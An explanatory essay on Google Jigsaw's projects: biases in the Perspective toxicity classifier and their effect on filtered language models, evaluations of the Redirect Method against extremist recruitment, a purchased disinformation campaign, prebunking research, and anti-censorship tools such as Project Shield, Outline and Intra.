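A similar problem arises when friends insult each other for fun. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) drew on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Software that ignores this purpose may silence the people it is supposed to protect. Hartmann and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Adding harmless examples of the word "queer" to the training data would help only up to a point, because the same sentence can be affectionate from a friend and abusive from a stranger.

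Perspective's errors also differed between languages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Nogara and others (2025) found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A German site that used an English site's threshold would remove too much. Ghosh and others (2021) found the opposite error in Hindi, where an abusive word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. That is only one pair of words, and the low score may reflect that Jigsaw had not yet covered Hindi, which was not among the languages that Rieder and Skop listed for Perspective that year.

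In a separate study, Hartmann and others (2025) found that Perspective also systematically missed implicit hate speech, which contains no obvious slur and relies on what the reader already knows. Other researchers found that it labelled counterspeech, in which people answer hate, as hateful. Perspective could therefore harm the same groups both by flagging their harmless comments and by letting through veiled attacks on them. Publishers could not solve both problems by adjusting the threshold, because lowering it would catch more of the attacks but also flag more of the harmless comments.

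### What biased filtering does to language models

Someone whose comment is wrongly rejected can complain, but nobody notices when a developer uses a classifier to remove text before training a language model. Hartmann and colleagues write that Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data with Perspective. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a fair model must handle both text *about* a group and text *by* its members, including their dialect, and such filtering could make it worse at both.

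Suppose that 1 per cent of the harmless text in a collection is in African-American English and the rest is in white-aligned English. A filter with the error rates of Sap and colleagues' first classifier would keep 53.7 per cent of the harmless African-American English text and 91 per cent of the rest. African-American English would then make up about 0.6 per cent of the remaining harmless text. Perspective's own error rates may well have been lower, but any filter that flags one dialect more often reduces that dialect's share.

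In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured what happens when developers use biased labels to make a model less toxic. They applied four techniques based on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One trained the model further on only harmless comments, two steered its word choice as it wrote, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

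All four made the output less toxic, but they also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, some kinds more than others. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One of the steering techniques multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The researchers had already used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the second set, so the model had got worse at text that Perspective had not flagged as toxic. At the strongest setting of the other steering technique, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times that on white-aligned English, up from about three times.

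Crowd workers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. They rated the altered models lower on African-American English for fluency, style and staying on topic. Xu and colleagues concluded that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to white-aligned English to get useful answers.

The experiment altered a finished model rather than filtering its original training data, so it supports the suspected mechanism but does not measure the effect of a Perspective filter. Developers still have good reason to filter, because much toxic text attacks the same minorities and a model trained on all of it may learn to repeat the attacks. However, they should check what else the filter removes.

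### Would an accurate classifier be fair?

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw published it or made it possible to collect. It documented the "gay" problem, released the data, and admitted that its first bias measure was flawed. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Perspective beat the academic models in tests by Tonneau and others (2025), so a publisher that rejected it for its biases might well have ended up with something worse. But Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders could measure a disparity between dialects but could not tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

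Rieder and Skop's main objection would apply even if Jigsaw had fixed every error. They argue that a classifier has to adopt somebody's idea of what counts as offensive, and that talk of "accuracy" and "bias" hides this choice. The term "toxicity" covers both trolling and justified outrage. Requiring civility can protect people from humiliation, but it can also force people with good reason to be angry to sound like people who have none. If many sites use the same models, one view of good conversation, probably an American one, could spread across the internet.

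Some evidence suggests that a single standard of toxicity suits people badly. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call comments toxic, and that tuning general classifiers such as Perspective to individuals improved accuracy by 86 per cent on average. Jigsaw had already built Tune, a browser extension that let readers choose how much toxicity to see on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. But personal settings change only what each reader sees. A newspaper still has to decide what to publish, and threats that one person hides remain visible to others.

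Rieder and Skop recognised that Perspective left publishers more freedom than the hidden moderation systems of large social networks did, because publishers chose the attributes, the thresholds and how much to automate. This weakens the charge of uniformity, although a small newspaper without engineers was likely to accept the defaults.

The charge that Perspective made publishers more dependent on Google is harder to answer. News organisations already relied on Google for much of their audience, advertising income and audience statistics, and Perspective added to their reliance on a company they were supposed to scrutinise. Rieder and Skop do not show that any publisher softened its reporting as a result. Their more practical worry, raised in 2021, five years before the shutdown, was what would happen if Google ended the project. They suggested that industry alliances, public institutions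 or civil society groups could offer competing moderation services, so that sites could choose between standards. The newer classifiers that accept a site's own rules partly answer the objection, but they can still misread a dialect, and few sites have the data to check whether this is happening.

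## Did the tools against extremism, disinformation and censorship work?

For the Redirect Method, people chose the search terms, wrote the advertisements and picked the videos, and Google's ordinary advertising system showed the advertisements to searchers. The method did not use a classifier to identify extremists, so other groups could copy it. Jigsaw hoped they would, and Google had no plans to build the method into its own search engine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine*.

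### How the Redirect Method worked

Jigsaw developed the method with Moonshot CVE, a London company that works against violent extremism. The pilot lasted from August 2015 to March 2016, including preparation and measurement, according to Moonshot's entry in the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method*. The advertisements ran for eight weeks from January 2016. Yasmin Green explained the steps at a public event that September, and the transcript is in the Brookings Institution's *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016):

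1. **Interviews.** Jigsaw asked former members and supporters of ISIS what they had looked for online. One British girl, who had tried to join at 13, said she had expected an "Islamic Disneyworld". She had skipped the reports of beheadings because she only looked at things she liked.
2. **Keywords.** The team listed searches that suggested sympathy and not just curiosity, such as ISIS slogans, respectful terms for its leader and the names of its media outlets. Someone following the news would probably be content with the BBC, whereas someone searching for an ISIS outlet wanted the group's own material.
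3. **Advertisements.** These were text above search results, images on other websites and short videos before YouTube clips. They took up the searcher's own questions and avoided preaching.
4. **Playlists.** A click led to a YouTube playlist in English or Arabic. The team drew on 116 existing videos by more than 83 creators, including citizen journalists, imams and defectors.

New Tactics' *The Redirect Method* lists five themes in ISIS propaganda that the playlists countered: good government, military strength, religious legitimacy, the call to jihad and the victimhood of Muslims. Jigsaw used existing videos because its audience distrusted official messages. Green told the Monitor that nobody has reason to suspect an agenda when a 19-year-old woman living in poverty tells viewers that ISIS fighters should go back to God.

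The advertisements were harder to get right. Ross Frenett, Moonshot's co-founder, said at Brookings that people clicked most on the ones that looked as if they might lead to "good ISIS content". Some had click rates above 10 per cent, while dull or openly anti-ISIS ones got less than 1 per cent. One video was so ambiguous that a few viewers asked whether it was an advertisement for ISIS. Moonshot and Jigsaw revised the method in 2018, partly because people tend to leave when they find something very different from what they searched for.

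### What the pilot's figures mean

Jigsaw's *Info Interventions* reports that the pilot reached 320,000 people and served 500,000 minutes of video. It is unclear what "reached" means here. In advertising, it normally means that people saw an advertisement, but the moderator at Brookings assumed that all 320,000 had clicked, and Green did not correct him. New Tactics made the same assumption.

The viewing figures are inconclusive. Viewers averaged about 94 seconds each if all 320,000 people watched, but almost 16 minutes if only one in ten did, which seems long for people who had been looking for something else. The total viewing time may also include video advertisements, which play without a click.

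The claimed click rate is also hard to check. RSIS's *Targeted Advertising for CVE* (2016) said it was three times that of a typical Google campaign, while New Tactics said three to four times. A later evaluation used 3.2 per cent as the average for search advertisements. Three times that is almost 10 per cent, which is close to the rate Frenett gave for his best advertisements. The claim therefore probably relied on a lower benchmark.

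Green said that Jigsaw could not measure how many people the campaign had persuaded not to join ISIS, but had learned that it could find its audience and get people to watch.

### From YouTube to Canada

YouTube adopted the method in July 2017, although Google had not been interested earlier in building it into search. Fortune (2017) reported the move a month after a relative of one of the London Bridge attackers said YouTube videos had influenced the attacker. People who searched YouTube for certain terms saw a playlist of videos rebutting recruiters' claims. YouTube planned to use machine learning to update the search terms. It called the model "proven", although the pilot had shown only that some people would watch such videos. YouTube said it would measure success by how much people engaged with the videos.

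Moonshot, Jigsaw and the Gen Next Foundation, a philanthropic group, then ran a five-month trial in the United States, covering white supremacists as well as ISIS sympathisers. Axios' *‘Redirecting’ extremists away from radical content* reported in 2018 that the trial diverted 1,300 searchers in 56,000 attempts, or 2.3 per cent. Axios called this 20 per cent better than the average Google search advertisement, which implies an average of 1.9 per cent. It is more than a quarter below average if the 3.2 per cent benchmark is used instead.

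Canada's government-funded programme ran from February 2019 to March 2020 and used more than 72,000 keywords in English, French and Arabic. Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) counts 171,382 appearances of its advertisements, 2,583 clicks and 58 hours of viewing. Someone who searched repeatedly could see many advertisements, so the number of appearances is not the number of people reached. About 1.5 per cent of appearances led to a click, and the average view lasted 53 seconds.

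Moonshot also tested whether more closely tailored advertisements and playlists would keep people watching. To its credit, it published the result, which was no statistically significant gain. The most useful improvement was adding keywords, which reaches more searchers but does not make the videos more persuasive.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the North American campaign in 2018. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, they found click rates of 3.2 per cent for the advertisements against jihadism and 2.2 per cent for those against the far right. Average viewing time ranged from 10 to 59 seconds across playlists. The advertisements exposed searchers to the videos, but RAND could not show that anyone's beliefs or behaviour had changed.

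A better evaluation could measure what people search for and watch, since it probably couldn't count how many were kept from terrorism. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people diverted in the US trial would otherwise have tried to join a violent group, and that the videos stopped half of them. The trial would have prevented less than one case, too few to detect. But an advertiser can randomly withhold the advertisements from half the eligible searchers, then compare what both halves search for and watch over the following months. A drop in extremist viewing among those shown the advertisements would be real evidence of an effect, though it would not prove that the campaign had prevented violence.

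Frenett proposed something close to this in 2016, when he said the second phase would focus on behaviour and compare groups that had received the messages with similar groups that had not. But in its 2021 report on Canada, Moonshot still measured success mainly by advertisements shown, clicks and viewing time. In its 2022 entry for the Radicalisation Awareness Network, it listed the same kinds of data and said they allowed "rigorous evaluation of the campaign's impact". Such data can show which advertisement attracts more clicks, but not what happened to the people who clicked. Facebook and several charities attempted a stronger test, described in *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*. The test used randomised comparisons to study people who engaged with Islamist extremist material.

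Research on similar campaigns gives little reason to assume that the effect was large. In *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) examined 30 reports on 25 live campaigns, which did not include the Redirect Method. They rated 21 reports as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. Only three studies tried to directly measure changes in attitudes to extremism, and these found either no significant change or a mix of better and worse results. None was designed to measure behaviour.

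The one high-quality study, a field experiment with a drama in West Africa, found that listeners became slightly less willing to justify violence, so such messages can have some effect. But people spend much longer listening to a drama than watching a video they leave within a minute.

The best argument for the Redirect Method is that it was cheap and left the search results in place. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Monitor that removing extremist material was a game of "whack-a-mole" and that offering people other views was better. If a campaign costs little and harms nobody, even a small chance of diverting a recruit may justify it. This argument supports running more trials, but it does little to show that the method works.

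### Objections to the targeting and the videos

A search term is poor evidence of what somebody believes. Moonshot's Canadian keywords included "Hitler was right", which suggests sympathy fairly clearly, but the campaign also recorded more than 25,000 searches for white supremacist conspiracy theories such as the "Great Replacement". Students, journalists and worried parents search for those too. An independent evaluator checked that Moonshot's staff agreed with one another when they rated the risk of search terms, but their agreement does not show that the searchers were at risk.

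Collecting information about searches raises a more serious problem than showing a harmless person an unwanted advertisement, which does little damage. *A Blueprint for Bypassing Extremism*, the project's description of its method, says the method respects users' privacy. In Canada, however, Moonshot divided its campaigns among 353 postcode areas in the six largest cities and reported very small counts. It traced three searches praising the mass murderer Elliot Rodger to one Toronto postcode area and pointed out that York University was there. This did not identify anyone, but it turned a government-funded advertising campaign into a form of monitoring. RSIS had warned in 2016 that fear of monitoring might drive people to encrypted channels, where nobody could show them an advertisement.

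Moonshot also advertised psychiatric support. In the US trial, people searching for extremist material were 48 per cent more likely than a control group to click on these advertisements, and those searching for the most violent material were 115 per cent more likely. Many former extremists say that such help was critical to leaving. Offering it seems more useful than arguing about theology, though the clicks do not show whether people had a mental illness or how many got help.

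Critics of Jigsaw's political role could reasonably ask who decides what counts as extremism. William McCants, the Brookings moderator, raised this question and spoke of "Orwellian" tones. Green answered that Jigsaw was giving people more information and that anyone could use the same advertising tools. The second claim isn't quite true, because Google bans terrorist advertisements, as she acknowledged minutes later. The ban is sensible, but it means Google sets the limits of the debate.

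The videos carry their own risks. Treacy and colleagues found that viewers of several campaigns reacted with anger or mistrust to the sponsors, and some suspected anti-Islamic propaganda. This is a problem for a method whose advertisements work best when they hide their purpose. The review also cites research by Schmitt and others (2018) suggesting that a platform may lead viewers from videos against extremism to extremist ones, because the two share topics and keywords. A carefully chosen playlist reduces this risk only while the viewer stays in it.

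### Buying trolls and teaching people to spot them

In March 2018 Jigsaw bought a disinformation campaign to find out how easily a private customer could get the kind that people associated with governments. Working with a security firm, it set up a fake website critical of Stalin and paid a Russian service $250 to attack it, Wired reported the following year. The service delivered 730 tweets from 25 accounts and about 100 posts on forums and blogs, for roughly 30 cents each.

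The experiment showed that such campaigns were cheap, but not that they persuaded anyone. It also funded the trade that Jigsaw was investigating and showed deceptive posts to readers who had not agreed to take part. Jigsaw could have tested the price just as well with a less political subject. Stalin is still divisive in Russia, and critics already accused Jigsaw of meddling abroad.

Assembler, an experimental tool that Jigsaw announced in 2020, was meant to help journalists check images. It combined several detectors, each designed to find a different sign of manipulation, such as a patch copied from one part of a picture to another. Using several detectors catches more kinds of forgery but can also raise more false alarms. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine images, about 23 per cent of genuine images will trigger at least one false alarm. A journalist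 would therefore need to know how reliable each detector was before trusting an alarm.

Jigsaw has much better evidence for prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. With researchers at Cambridge and Bristol, it made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) reports tests of the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study of 22,632 YouTube users. In the field study, people shown a video as an advertisement were about 5 per cent better at recognising the technique than a control group.

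The gain was small but real, and it was measured among ordinary YouTube users. If it means five percentage points, one more person answers correctly for every 20 who watch a video. Someone who recognises a technique in a quiz may still believe or share a false story.

Jigsaw also advertises a more impressive figure on its website, saying that 73 per cent of people who watched a prebunking video were more likely to spot misinformation consistently. This figure is hard to interpret, because a randomised experiment compares the average results of two groups and does not normally show which individuals improved.

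Later research was fairly encouraging about how long the effect lasts. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of texts and videos could last a month, and that reminders helped as the effect faded. An advertiser can supply reminders cheaply, but choosing what to warn people about is harder. A video on scapegoating can apply to any political side, but Jigsaw also made videos against particular claims, including hostile stories about Ukrainian refugees, and such videos require somebody to decide which claims are false or misleading.

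Another approach interrupts people before they share something. In survey experiments with more than 30,000 participants in 16 countries, Jigsaw and its academic partners asked people to think about accuracy before they rated how willing they were to share true and false headlines. Jigsaw reports that people who received accuracy tips were 50 per cent more discerning. The experiments measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do when a story makes them angry.

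### Keeping websites and connections open

The tools against censorship are easier to judge because users can check whether a blocked page loads. Project Shield protects news sites, human rights groups and similar organisations from attacks in which thousands of machines flood a website with requests. Requests go first to Google's servers, which filter out hostile traffic, answer many of the legitimate ones from stored copies and pass the rest to the site.

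Project Shield had a public test in September 2016, when an attack of about 620 gigabits per second hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, dropped him. The site went offline, then came back under Project Shield. Few news organisations could afford that much protection themselves, but using Project Shield makes them more dependent on Google.

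Jigsaw's other tools are meant to get around government blocks on websites. An early one, uProxy, let someone in a censored country connect through a friend's computer elsewhere. Outline lets an organisation set up a virtual private network (VPN) on a server it rents and controls, then give its staff access keys. Their traffic to the server is encrypted, so whoever runs the local network cannot see which sites they visit. A censor can block a large commercial VPN by blocking its known servers, but has to find each small private one separately. Users must still trust whoever runs the server.

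Intra, an Android app, protects a smaller part of the connection. Before a phone opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and a censor can block the site by sending back a false answer. Intra encrypts the lookup and sends it to a server outside the censor's control. This defeats a common and easy method of censorship without slowing the rest of the connection much, but it does not help when the censor blocks the numerical address itself.
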